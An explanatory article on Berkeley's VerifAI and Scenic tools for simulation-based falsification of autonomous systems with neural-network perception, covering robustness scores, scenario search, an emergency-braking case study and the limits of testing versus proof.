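# VerifAI and Scenic: Berkeley's tools for finding failures in systems that contain neural networks

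## What falsification is and what the two tools do

Scenic is a programming language for describing the surroundings in which a car, an aircraft or a robot may have to work. A Scenic program defines a scenario, which is a probability distribution over situations. For example, a scenario might include a badly parked car whose exact position and angle vary at random within stated limits. Each sample from that distribution is a scene, a concrete arrangement of objects that a simulator can load. The program can also specify how other cars and pedestrians behave during the simulation. Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and six colleagues designed the language, which first appeared in a technical report from the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2018. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *Scenic* that such a program also serves as a model of the environment, because it states the conditions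 under which the designers expect their system to work.

VerifAI is a toolkit that searches those situations for ones in which the system fails. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes its first version, written by seven people, five of whom also helped design Scenic. The Scenic program defines what may vary, and VerifAI picks a test from that range. A separate simulator, such as one for driving or flight, runs the test and returns a trace, the record of where everything was at each moment. A monitor scores the trace against the requirement, and VerifAI can use the score to choose the next test. This automated search for a violation is called falsification. A run that breaks the requirement, together with the conditions that produced it, is a counterexample.

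VerifAI's documentation describes falsification as "bug-finding", which is about right. The group's papers often use the word "formal". It means that the scenario and the requirement are precise enough for a program to act on, not that the tools prove systems safe. The tools simulate the scenario and check the results against the requirement.

### The closed loop

Most of these systems have the same structure. A perception component, usually a neural network, uses camera or laser data to estimate, for example, how far away a pedestrian is or how far a plane has strayed from the centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer and brake. The vehicle's movement changes what the camera records, and the network makes its next estimate from the new image. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

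Mistakes in a control loop have different consequences from mistakes on a fixed set of photographs. A network that misjudges one frame in fifty may do no harm if the following frames correct the error before the car has gone far, but estimates that are slightly off, always to the same side, can steer a plane towards the edge of the runway. Accuracy on stored images is a poor guide to which of these will happen, because the test doesn't include the vehicle's motion.

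Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to write the requirement for the network on its own. Dreossi and colleagues considered a formal specification of a perception component extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write. It would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. "Keep 2.5 metres away from the pedestrian" is easy to specify by comparison, because it concerns physical quantities for which the simulator has exact values.

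A requirement of that sort concerns the pedestrian as well as the car, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that testing has to cover the system and its environment together. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) ask whether system S, running with environment E, satisfies specification φ. The drawback of testing the whole loop is that the score from a failed run doesn't show whether the network or the controller was to blame, so somebody has to work that out afterwards.

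### From a requirement to a number

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for requirements about time. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", and the metric form, which VerifAI uses by default, allows time limits on them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the main safety requirement for a car turning near a pedestrian as

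G(dist > 2.5 m)

where G, for "globally", means at every moment of the run. The odd-looking 2.5 comes from how they measured. Their distance ran from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its own centre.

Taken literally, the formula is either true or false of a given run. VerifAI can also compute a satisfaction value, written ρ, which much of the literature calls robustness. For this requirement it is the smallest margin over the whole run:

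ρ = minimum over time of (dist − 2.5)

Two invented runs, sampled once a second, show how it works.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 12.0 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Run A, distance − 2.5 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | **0.7** | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 12.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Run B, distance − 2.5 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 | **−0.4** | 0.3 | 3.5 |

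Run A passes with ρ = 0.7 and run B fails with ρ = −0.4. Run B is too close at only one of its six samples, and its average margin is comfortable, but ρ is the minimum margin because a rule that begins with "always" must hold at every sample. Scores from actual simulations are calculated the same way. A run in which the car came within 2.23 m scored −0.27, and one with a closest approach of 4.05 m scored 1.55.

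A negative score means the run violated the formula, not necessarily that there was a crash. The side of that car is only 0.95 m from its centre, so a pedestrian level with the door and 2.4 m from the centre is well clear of the car, but the run still fails. Someone chose the formula as a stand-in for safety, so the score measures safety only as well as the formula does.

The number generalises to any formula in the logic. Fainekos and Pappas defined it for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. An inequality becomes a margin, "always" and "and" become a minimum, "eventually" and "or" become a maximum, and "not" flips the sign. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) gives the example of a requirement that a car reach 80 km/h within ten seconds, for which one run scores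 20 and another 0. Under the maximum rule, these scores mean that the first car peaked at 100 km/h in that time and the second at 80.

Requirements can nest these operators. Boeing wanted an experimental taxiing system to keep a plane within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline. For tests in which the plane starts further out than that, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, weakened the rule: within ten seconds the plane must come within 1.5 m, and from then on it must stay there. "Eventually, within ten seconds" contributes a maximum over starting times t, and "from then on" contributes a minimum over everything after t:

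ρ = maximum over t from 0 to 10 of [ minimum over t′ ≥ t of (1.5 − deviation at t′) ]

Suppose readings taken every five seconds, beginning at the start of the run, show a plane 6.0, 2.8, 1.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 m off the centreline. The margins are −4.5, −1.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.0. The worst margin is −4.5 counting from the start, −1.3 counting from five seconds, and 0.4 counting from ten seconds. The best of those three is 0.4, so the run passes. If the plane had been 2.0 m off the centreline at 20 seconds, the three worst margins would have been −4.5, −1.3 and −0.5, and the run would have failed with ρ = −0.5.

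The latest permitted starting time always gives the largest minimum, because dropping early readings can never lower a minimum. So the formula amounts to "from ten seconds on, stay within 1.5 m". This also means that ρ measures only distance. If a plane settles half a second late, its score depends on how far out it was after the deadline, not on how late it settled.

A robustness score of exactly zero (ρ = 0) can occur whether the requirement is met or violated. For example, a distance of exactly 2.5 m violates "greater than 2.5", while a deviation of exactly 1.5 m satisfies "at most 1.5".

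### Searching for low scores

Suppose a run scores 3.1 when a pedestrian steps out eight seconds after the car sets off, and 0.7 when the delay is nine seconds. Both runs pass. If the result were only pass or fail, the two runs would look identical, and a search would have no guidance until it happened to hit a failure, which could take a very long time if failures are rare. The lower score at nine seconds is a reason to try ten seconds next.

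Testers can use ρ to turn the search for bugs into a minimisation problem. They search the permitted conditions x for the one whose run has the lowest ρ, and stop when the value drops below zero. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces this idea to work by Fainekos and Pappas in 2006 and says the graded score is key to it, because hill-climbing methods need a slope. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, the practical benefit is that testers can use existing optimisers. These need only the input conditions and the resulting score, so they can treat the network, the controller and the simulator as a single black box, however many parameters the network has.

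The number is hard to minimise. Corso and colleagues note that it can be non-smooth. This happens because the worst moment of a run can jump from one second to another as conditions change, as the table above shows. They also warn that variables with large values can dominate it. If a rule combines a distance in metres with a speed in kilometres per hour, the number is the minimum of two margins in different units, so the choice of units partly determines which margin the search reduces. An optimiser can also stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. VerifAI therefore offers both active samplers, which use earlier scores, and passive samplers, which ignore them and spread the tests out.

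The choice of what to vary matters as much as the search method. The network's input is an image, and a colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over 900,000 numbers. That is far too many for a black-box search, which would have to choose them all for every frame of a run. Methods that use a network's internals to alter pixels directly can find failures, but typically in images with faint, carefully arranged noise that a camera on a runway is unlikely to record.

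VerifAI instead searches a semantic feature space, whose dimensions are conditions a person would use to describe the situation. For the Boeing system there were six: the plane's starting position (two numbers), its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The simulator draws the images from those values, so the light matches the time of day and the view matches the plane's position. Fremont and colleagues stress that failures found this way could easily arise in the real world. Each failure also comes with a description, such as "overcast, four in the afternoon, three metres left of the centreline", which gives an engineer a starting point for diagnosing it.

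The weakness is that the search covers only the features someone chose to include. If nobody made puddles a feature, no test has a puddle in it, and the search will not find a failure that a puddle would have caused.

### Counterexamples, estimates and proofs

A counterexample proves that the system broke its requirement under particular conditions in a particular simulator, however many other runs succeed. It does not show how often those conditions occur, and whether the real vehicle would fail the same way depends on how faithful the simulator is. Fremont and colleagues caution that some simulators and driving software produce different runs from the same settings, so the failure may not repeat exactly.

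A finite run must also be able to violate the requirement, as it can with "never come within 2.5 m". No finite run can violate "eventually reach the centreline" without a deadline, because the plane might still get there after the recording stops. The taxiing rule avoids this problem by setting a ten-second limit, after which any excursion is a violation.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system has none, nor does it establish a failure rate. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with more sampling, but that ruling out failures in a black box could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), including Fremont and Seshia, state in *ScenicProver* that falsification gives no probabilistic guarantee.

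Estimating a failure rate requires statistical model checking. The tester draws runs at random from the scenario and uses the share that satisfy the specification to estimate this rate. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) note in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* that the number of runs required for a given confidence follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random draws can stray from the true value. By that bound, 738 independent runs are enough for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, while an estimate within one point requires more than 18,000.

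This calculation is valid only if the samples are drawn at random. An active sampler concentrates its tests in regions where failures are likely, so if 300 of its 1,000 runs fail, that doesn't mean the system fails 30% of the time without a correction for how the tests were chosen. Even a properly sampled estimate depends on the scenario. It is the probability of success if weather, positions and pedestrians occur in the proportions set by the Scenic program, and if the simulator models the physics correctly. A program that makes rain as likely as sunshine gives the same estimate for Seattle and Phoenix, even though Seattle gets far more rain. Vin and colleagues rank such evidence below formal proof but still find it useful, and they point out that certification in civil aviation routinely relies on arguments that combine evidence of mixed strength.

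A successful proof shows that no counterexample exists in a stated set of cases, including those nobody thought to simulate, so there is no sampling error. But it requires a mathematical model of the system that is small enough to reason about, and the conclusion holds only for that model. A proof about idealised brakes, for example, does not cover worn ones. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that such methods could handle small neural networks but generally not networks with millions of parameters.

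A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs meet some condition for every input in a given set, such as every image that differs from a particular photograph by less than a fixed amount. A proof for that set covers only the network's behaviour near that photograph. Whether the plane stays on the runway also depends on the controller, the tyres and the next few hundred images, so Dreossi and colleagues described work on verifying networks as complementary to their own.

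## How the Berkeley group came to test whole systems instead of proving properties of networks

Sanjit Seshia started out proving properties of computer hardware. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he built a verifier called UCLID with Randal Bryant and Shuvendu Lahiri, which they presented in 2002. UCLID relies on a decision procedure, an algorithm that determines the answer to every yes-or-no question of a certain kind. For example, such a procedure can prove that no numbers satisfy x > y, y > z and z > x at once.

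The user gives UCLID a description of, say, a processor, and a property that the processor should have. The tool can leave out detail that the property doesn't depend on, for example by treating the adder as an unknown function and assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It then expresses a violation of the property as a long formula of true-or-false variables, and a program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a counterexample. If there are none, the property holds in every case that the formula covers.

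This method suits chips because the circuit description defines the system exactly and the outside world can affect it only through known connections. Seshia joined Berkeley in 2005, and his group later worked on machines that have neither advantage.

### Engines and gearboxes

In a cyber-physical system, software controls machinery. Carmakers typically design an engine controller as a block diagram in Simulink, a commercial modelling program, and simulate it together with a model of the engine. *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, says these combined models are hard to analyse because they have nonlinear dynamics, look-up tables, a lot of switching, components with no model, and a modelling language whose meaning is unclear. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh worked at Toyota's technical centre, and the slides describe joint work with Seshia and Alexandre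 Donzé at Berkeley, which did not yet involve neural networks.

Engineers also often had no precise requirement to prove. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) give "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle" as examples of what engineers had to work from. They therefore extracted the requirements from the model itself. They used Breach, a tool for analysing such systems that Donzé had published in 2010, and extended it to search for violations.

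The user writes a template with blanks, such as "after T seconds, the error stays below E". The program fills in the strictest values of T and E that all the simulations so far satisfy. It then searches for a simulation that breaks the resulting requirement, by minimising the satisfaction value ρ. If it finds one, it adds that simulation to the collection and fits the values again; otherwise it stops. On a simple model of an automatic gearbox, the rule "never above 120 mph or 4,500 rpm" turned out to be false, and the program arrived at limits of 155 mph and 4,858 rpm instead.

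They also tried the method on an experimental diesel engine controller, a model with more than 4,000 blocks. To find the highest peak in air pressure, the program tried seven limits that the search found simulations to exceed, then an eighth for which it found none. This took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours. When they asked how quickly the pressure settles, the fitted settling time rose almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The pressure was oscillating, which the designers confirmed was a real bug caused by a wrong value in a look-up table.

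This is a good argument for simulation, which revealed the bug without a proof and without anyone first writing down exactly what the controller should do. Jin and colleagues had considered tools that give guarantees, but in their experience these "have not scaled" to such models. Toyota partly funded Donzé's and Seshia's share of the work.

The group still used proof in some of its work. *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (2016), a talk by the Toyota engineers Yamaguchi and Kaga with Donzé and Seshia, paired simulation with model checking, an automated way of proving properties of software.

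### Five challenges and five principles

In 2016 Carnegie Mellon held a workshop on safety and control for AI and asked for white papers. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) responded with *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which describes five obstacles to verifying systems that use machine learning and offers a principle for dealing with each.

| Challenge | Why it is hard | Principle proposed in 2016 |
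|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything in city traffic that matters, let alone predict it | Work out which assumptions about the surroundings are enough for safety, and monitor them while the system runs |
| Writing the specification | Recognising a person has no mathematical definition | Specify the behaviour of the whole system |
| Modelling systems that learn | Networks are complicated, and further training changes them | Use simplified models of the network, and explanations of its outputs |
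| Generating training and test data | Artificial inputs must be realistic as well as difficult | Generate inputs at random under formal constraints |
| Scaling up | Vehicles combine continuous motion, switching and chance | Build new engines for run-time, quantitative and learning-based verification |

The advice on specifications did the most to shape VerifAI. Seshia and colleagues introduced it with a saying among researchers: "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". Their example was a requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object, which can be stated without mentioning the network.

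To generate data, they looked to control improvisation, which Daniel Fremont, later one of Scenic's designers, had published with Donzé, Seshia and David Wessel in 2015. An improviser produces random examples under a hard constraint (the input is legal), a soft constraint (it resembles real-world examples) and a constraint on how random the output is. Scenic does a similar job with a probability distribution and declared constraints.

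The group has made less progress on the environment principle. A car that must keep its distance would need to identify assumptions under which it stays safe, for instance about the speeds and intentions of nearby drivers, and check them with its own sensors. In 2016 the group could extract such assumptions only in simple cases, and the 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* still describes the problem as largely unsolved.

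In October 2017, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry revised the list. They made data generation part of the challenge of scaling up and added a new challenge, designing systems to be correct from the start. By 2020 they had added semantic feature spaces to the principles and named VerifAI and Scenic as tools that put the principles into practice. Communications of the ACM published another version in July 2022, which Seshia discusses in the magazine's video *Toward Verified AI*.

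The goal also changed, from designing systems that are "provably correct" in 2016 to "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" by 2020. This was a smaller retreat than it looks, because the 2016 version already counted simulation guided by a formal specification as formal verification. It also gave a theoretical reason for accepting less than proof. A car is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, and even for linear hybrid systems no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state. Researchers could therefore look for tractable special cases, or settle for methods that miss some violations or report false ones.

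This result rules out only a method that works in every case. Someone may still find a proof for a particular car with a particular controller, so the case for simulation also needs practical reasons.

### The argument for testing the whole system

The group gave those reasons in several papers. Put together, they come to five claims:

1. Nobody can write a specification of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.
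2. Many of a network's errors do not endanger the vehicle.
3. The inputs and the networks are too large for proof.
4. Nobody fully knows the environment.
5. The simulators that industry uses are black boxes.

The group made two separate decisions, to write its requirements for the whole system and to check them by simulation. The difficulty of defining a pedestrian is a reason for the first but not the second, because one could write requirements for the whole vehicle and still try to prove that it meets them.

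This claim seems right for recognition tasks such as identifying a pedestrian, but it would be equally true of a handwritten program, since the difficulty lies in defining the task. Many networks do other things, and engineers can write down what some of them should do. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a network verifier, and tried it on 45 small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left". One requirement was that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex could prove that a network met such requirements for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges.

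Boeing's taxiing network falls somewhere in between. Its output includes the plane's distance from the centreline, so it is easy to specify that this estimate should be wrong by less than half a metre. It is hard to specify the images for which that should be true, because a verifier can't use a definition like "every image that the camera might record on this runway". Researchers have since proved properties of that network, so this obstacle doesn't rule out proofs either.

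In 2020, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed starting with the requirement for the whole system and deriving constraints on the network's inputs and outputs that would guarantee the system met it. These constraints needn't be readable by people, but they would partially specify the network, so a tool could then analyse it separately.

Some detector errors do no harm. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If its detector misses a stationary lorry at 60 m but picks it up at 50 m, the car stops with 25 m to spare. If the detector doesn't pick up the lorry until 20 m, the car hits it at about 9 m/s. Both cases violate the property that the detector never misses a lorry, so an engineer trying to verify that property might spend weeks on the harmless one.

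So the claim is true, but whether an error by the network is harmless depends on the rest of the system. At 30 m/s the same car needs 56 m to stop, so if the network first detects the lorry at 50 m, the car hits it at 10 m/s. Anyone who changes the speed, the brakes or the controller has to test again. A proof about the detector alone would still hold after all those changes, which is an advantage in a product that gets regular updates. In its 2017 study of emergency braking, the group instead used the rest of the system to decide which of the network's errors to look for.

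The size of networks is a much weaker argument against proving their properties than it was in 2020. That year Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry mentioned that some of the networks in their experiments had up to 60 million parameters, and at the time Corso and colleagues thought networks that large were generally too big to verify. By 2022 the annual competition for network verifiers, VNN-COMP, included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the leading tools could prove some of the properties set for it.

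They proved narrow properties, each about changes to a particular photograph, which could affect anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. The difficulty of verification depends heavily on how much the inputs may vary, and conditions on a wet street at dusk vary far more than that. Proving something about the whole closed loop is even harder, because the proof has to include some model of the camera. The parameter count is no longer a good reason to rule out proof, but the range of inputs still is, at least for cameras. This brings back the problem of defining which images count.

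Pomalapally and colleagues, writing at Berkeley in 2026, still call traditional verification "largely inapplicable" to modern AI systems, arguing that it needs an explicit and tractable model, which an opaque system doesn't provide. This seems too strong in general, since a network's owner has its weights, which are a completely explicit model even though a person can't read them. The claim is more convincing for a full driving system in a simulator.

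Hardware verifiers usually deal with an unknown environment by allowing it to do anything within broad limits. If a property holds even then, it holds in reality. This doesn't work on a road, because if other drivers may do anything, one of them can always ram the car. The verifier then reports many crashes that no design could prevent. A probability distribution over other drivers' behavior lets a tester concentrate on plausible traffic.

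This is a good argument for describing the environment with probabilities, but a much weaker one for simulation, because a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, ranks the unknowns by difficulty. The easiest are parameters, such as the position of a parked car, and he places Scenic at this level. Unknown behaviour is harder, and he would learn it from data. The hardest are objects and agents that nobody thought of. For these he suggests monitoring assumptions at run time, which the group still finds very difficult.

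In the 2019 paper on VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues call their focus on simulation "a pragmatic choice" and explain that treating the simulator as a black box lets the tool work with the range of simulators used in industry. They also call network verification "complementary" to their own work, so their claim is that a toolkit built this way will be useful to more people, not that simulation is better than proof.

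That seems a reasonable bet, given what the Toyota models were like, but a search that can't look inside the simulator can't calculate which small change to the scene would lower the score fastest. The 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a renderer with the right mathematical properties, such as differentiability, would make a directed search easier. The claim is also about industry's habits, which can change. A company that has the network's weights and a decent model of its own vehicle can attempt things that VerifAI was not built to do.

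### What an empty search is worth

The main argument for proof is that it leaves no gaps in the set of inputs it covers. If a scenario has six conditions, testing ten values of each in every combination takes a million runs. At about 6.7 seconds per simulation, as in the diesel engine study, those runs would take 77 days on one machine and still establish nothing for certain about the values in between. A clever search needs far fewer runs to find a failure, but if it finds none, the untested values could still cause one.

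The gearbox study shows that a search can mislead when it finds no failure. Jin and colleagues wanted to know the shortest time that the gearbox could stay in second gear. They first used S-TaLiRo, an earlier falsification tool, and in 130 simulations it found no run in which the gearbox stayed there for less than 1.79 seconds. Breach then found a run in which it stayed for about 0.1 seconds, less than a tenth of that time. Jin and colleagues attributed this largely to how they had described the driver's inputs in Breach, where they could vary the moment of first acceleration and rule out pressing both pedals at once. They doubted that the comparison was fair to S-TaLiRo, and it probably wasn't.

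The gearbox model had only two inputs and no neural network. There are many more ways to describe the inputs badly for a car with a camera. In his 2021 talk, Seshia argued that falsification can scale only if it is compositional, meaning that a tool analyses the parts separately and combines the results. Proofs of large systems usually work that way too, using contracts that state what each part assumes and guarantees. According to the 2020 version of the group's paper, no theory of such contracts yet existed for AI-based systems, and perception was the hardest part because nobody could fully specify what it should guarantee. Vin and colleagues have since built contracts that can be supported by test evidence for some components and proof for others.

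## Emergency braking with an image classifier

Two years before VerifAI, the group studied a simulated car that used a neural network to see, and looked for mistakes by the network that could make the car crash (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*). As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked temporal-logic requirements on a physical system with a learned component. A longer journal version with the same title (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2019) added a second example.

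### The braking system

The car is a Simulink model with a four-speed automatic gearbox and an emergency braking controller. A stationary vehicle is in the road ahead. Radar measures the distance to it, but only within 30 m. Beyond that, the controller depends on a camera and an image classifier, a neural network that detects whether there is a vehicle ahead.

The controller works out how soon a collision would happen and chooses one of four modes. In safe mode it does nothing. In warning mode the driver should brake, and if the driver doesn't, the controller switches to braking mode and slows the car itself. In the last mode, it applies the brakes fully to limit the damage from an unavoidable crash. If the network reports a vehicle beyond the radar's range, the controller goes into warning mode.

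The distance to the vehicle must never reach zero, so ρ is the smallest distance during the run. The search covers starting speeds up to 40 mph, starting distances up to 60 m, and every possible colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. Speed and distance alone would be easy to search, but the number of possible pictures has more than four million digits.

### Two imaginary networks

Dreossi and colleagues therefore split the problem, an approach they call compositional falsification:

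1. Replace the network with one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car meets the requirement.
2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong, which here means that it never reports the vehicle.
3. Remove the second set from the first. This leaves the starting conditions from which the car is safe with perfect vision and crashes without it.
4. Generate pictures that match those conditions, and look for ones that the real network gets wrong.
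5. Run the complete system on those pictures.

The journal version calls the set found in step 3 the region of uncertainty. The first three steps need no pictures, because the imaginary networks' answers don't depend on what the camera records. Breach, the tool from the engine studies, does the searching in these steps and in the last one.

This example uses invented numbers. A car brakes at a steady 5 m/s² with no delay. It starts braking at once if the network is right, or when the radar picks up the obstacle at 30 m if the network is wrong. Each cell shows the result with the always-right network, then with the always-wrong one.

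| Starting speed | Distance needed to stop | Start at 35 m | Start at 45 m | Start at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | safe / safe | safe / safe | safe / safe |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | crash / crash | **safe / crash** | **safe / crash** |
| 25 m/s | 62.5 m | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |

At 15 m/s the radar alone can stop the car in time, and at 25 m/s the car brakes too late even with a perfect classifier. The network affects whether the car stops in time in only two of the nine cases, so a tester needs pictures only of vehicles 45 m and 60 m away.

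Even there, a miss may be harmless, like the late detection of the lorry in the previous section. A car that starts 60 m from another vehicle at 20 m/s still stops in time if the network detects that vehicle before the gap shrinks to 40 m. This is why step 5 runs the complete system.

### Finding the network's mistakes

The team tested two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and neither was specific to driving.

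To make the test pictures, a program placed an image of a car on a photograph of a desert road. It varied the car's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A companion paper, *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017), explains how to keep such pictures plausible. The program finds the point where the sides of the road appear to meet, and makes the car smaller the closer it is to that point.

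The program put a car in every picture, so any answer other than "car" is a mistake. This avoids the difficulty of defining a car in pixels.

Each network classified 1,000 pictures. The team chose the settings with a lattice sequence, which spreads points evenly through a space. Random points form clumps and leave gaps, so an even spread is less likely to miss a patch of failures, although it can still miss a small enough one.

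The program then interpolated between the 1,000 answers to build a simplified classifier, which predicts the network's answer from the three settings without drawing a picture. On 300 new random combinations of settings, the simplified classifier disagreed with AlexNet 8.67% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.33%. These percentages measure the approximation's error, not how often the networks missed cars.

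Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures than AlexNet. AlexNet tended to recognise the car when it was in one of the two lanes and miss it when it was in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's training set may have had too few pictures of cars there. Inception-v3 made one isolated mistake among a cluster of correct answers. Such a mistake is easy to overlook, and interpolation could hide it.

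The companion paper also reports blind spots in networks that locate objects within a picture. In 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road, SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, had trouble with cars at one position on the right. Yolo, a general-purpose detector, had trouble with cars on the far left. Because the pictures used only one car and one background, the results show where to look next but not how either detector performs on roads in general.

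### Which mistakes caused a crash

For the full runs with AlexNet, the team chose starting conditions from the region of uncertainty. They used dark pictures with the car in the middle of the road, where the stand-in predicted that AlexNet would miss it. Three of these runs ended in a collision. For two of the three, the team then moved the car in the picture to one side, where the stand-in predicted a correct answer, and changed nothing else.

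| Starting speed | Starting distance | ρ, car in the middle | ρ, car at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | not reported |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | 12.41 |

The comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment. The controller uses only the distance along the road, so in this model the car's sideways position affects only the picture. Moving the car sideways turned both collisions into stops with at least 9 m to spare, so the difference in outcome came from the network's output.

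Since ρ is the smallest distance, a value of −24.60 implies that the simulation continued after the impact and the car ended up 24.6 m past the obstacle. The large negative scores therefore don't mean that the crashes were especially violent.

The crashes are odd because the radar should have detected the obstacle at 30 m, and stopping from 25 mph in that distance takes only about 2.1 m/s² of braking, which is gentle for a car on a dry road. Even 31 mph needs only 3.2 m/s². Dreossi and colleagues don't explain this in their account of the runs. Perhaps the model's brakes are weak, or the controller reacts slowly without an early warning. Either way, a better controller might have prevented these crashes without any change to AlexNet.

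Three other candidates were harmless: 28 mph from 50 m, 24 mph from 35 m and 25 mph from 45 m, with scores between 7.40 and 9.93. The journal version calls them "benign" misclassifications. If they do lie in the region of uncertainty, the network must have recognised the vehicle early enough for the car to stop, because by definition a car in that region crashes if the network is wrong all the way to the obstacle.

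Inception-v3's isolated mistake did not affect the outcome because the picture showed a car 4.88 m away, and at that distance the controller uses radar and ignores the network. The approaching car crashes from that distance at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph.

### What the split saves and what it assumes

Most of the time saved comes from checking images without simulating a drive. A network can classify 1,000 images quickly, and the simulator needs to run only for the few that might matter. An engineer who changes the brakes can also keep the map of the network's mistakes and recalculate only the region of uncertainty.

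The experiment could have been more efficient. The reported distances are all consistent with a scale on which 1 stands for 200 m, so only about 150 of the 1,000 evenly spread pictures would show a car between 30 m and 60 m away. The rest covered distances where the network's answer could not matter or that the braking tests did not include. Sampling only the region of uncertainty would have shown the mistakes that could affect braking in much more detail.

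The method also assumes that the pictures represent what a camera would record. Dreossi and colleagues set the link between distance and picture by hand, and they note that a simulator or renderer could supply it instead. A more serious concern is that a network that misses a pasted car might not miss a real one in the same place, because it might be reacting to the way the program combined the images. The study has no photographs of real cars in matching positions, so this can't be ruled out. The collisions are best read as evidence that the method works, but they don't establish how AlexNet would perform on a road.

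A less obvious assumption is that the always-wrong network is the worst possible one. This is reasonable if the controller reacts only to the network's current output, but many controllers also use earlier outputs. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives an example from highway simulations. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s, emergency braking came late and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected.

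A controller might slow the car as a precaution if the network has detected nothing for two seconds. A completely blind network would trigger this precaution, but one that detected the obstacle every second would keep resetting the timer, so the car might go faster for longer. Some starting conditions could then be safe with both imaginary networks but unsafe with a real one, and this method would never test them.

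In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) avoid this assumption by searching the whole closed loop. They vary the scene, simulate the complete system and score the result. Every test requires a full simulation, but this approach catches mistakes that matter only when they occur in a certain order. They also write requirements for perception itself, such as correctly classifying a road user within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar, a laser scanner. A program can check this using the simulator's data on what is visible and when. Such requirements seem to me a useful middle course because they can distinguish a late detection from a bad decision by the controller.

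In principle, the split could also support a proof. According to the journal version, a verifier would have to prove the simplified systems safe and then deal with the whole region of uncertainty. The braking study only searched by simulation, so even the borders of its region of uncertainty are estimates. Vin and colleagues have since studied emergency braking again, using a contract for each component.

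### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, turned the braking method into a general scheme and set it against the usual research on fooling networks. Much of that research looks for the smallest change to a picture that produces a wrong label. The fast gradient sign method, for example, adds

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

to the picture. L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would make the answer worse. The method then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. A person may not notice the difference, but the network may now see a stop sign as a yield sign.

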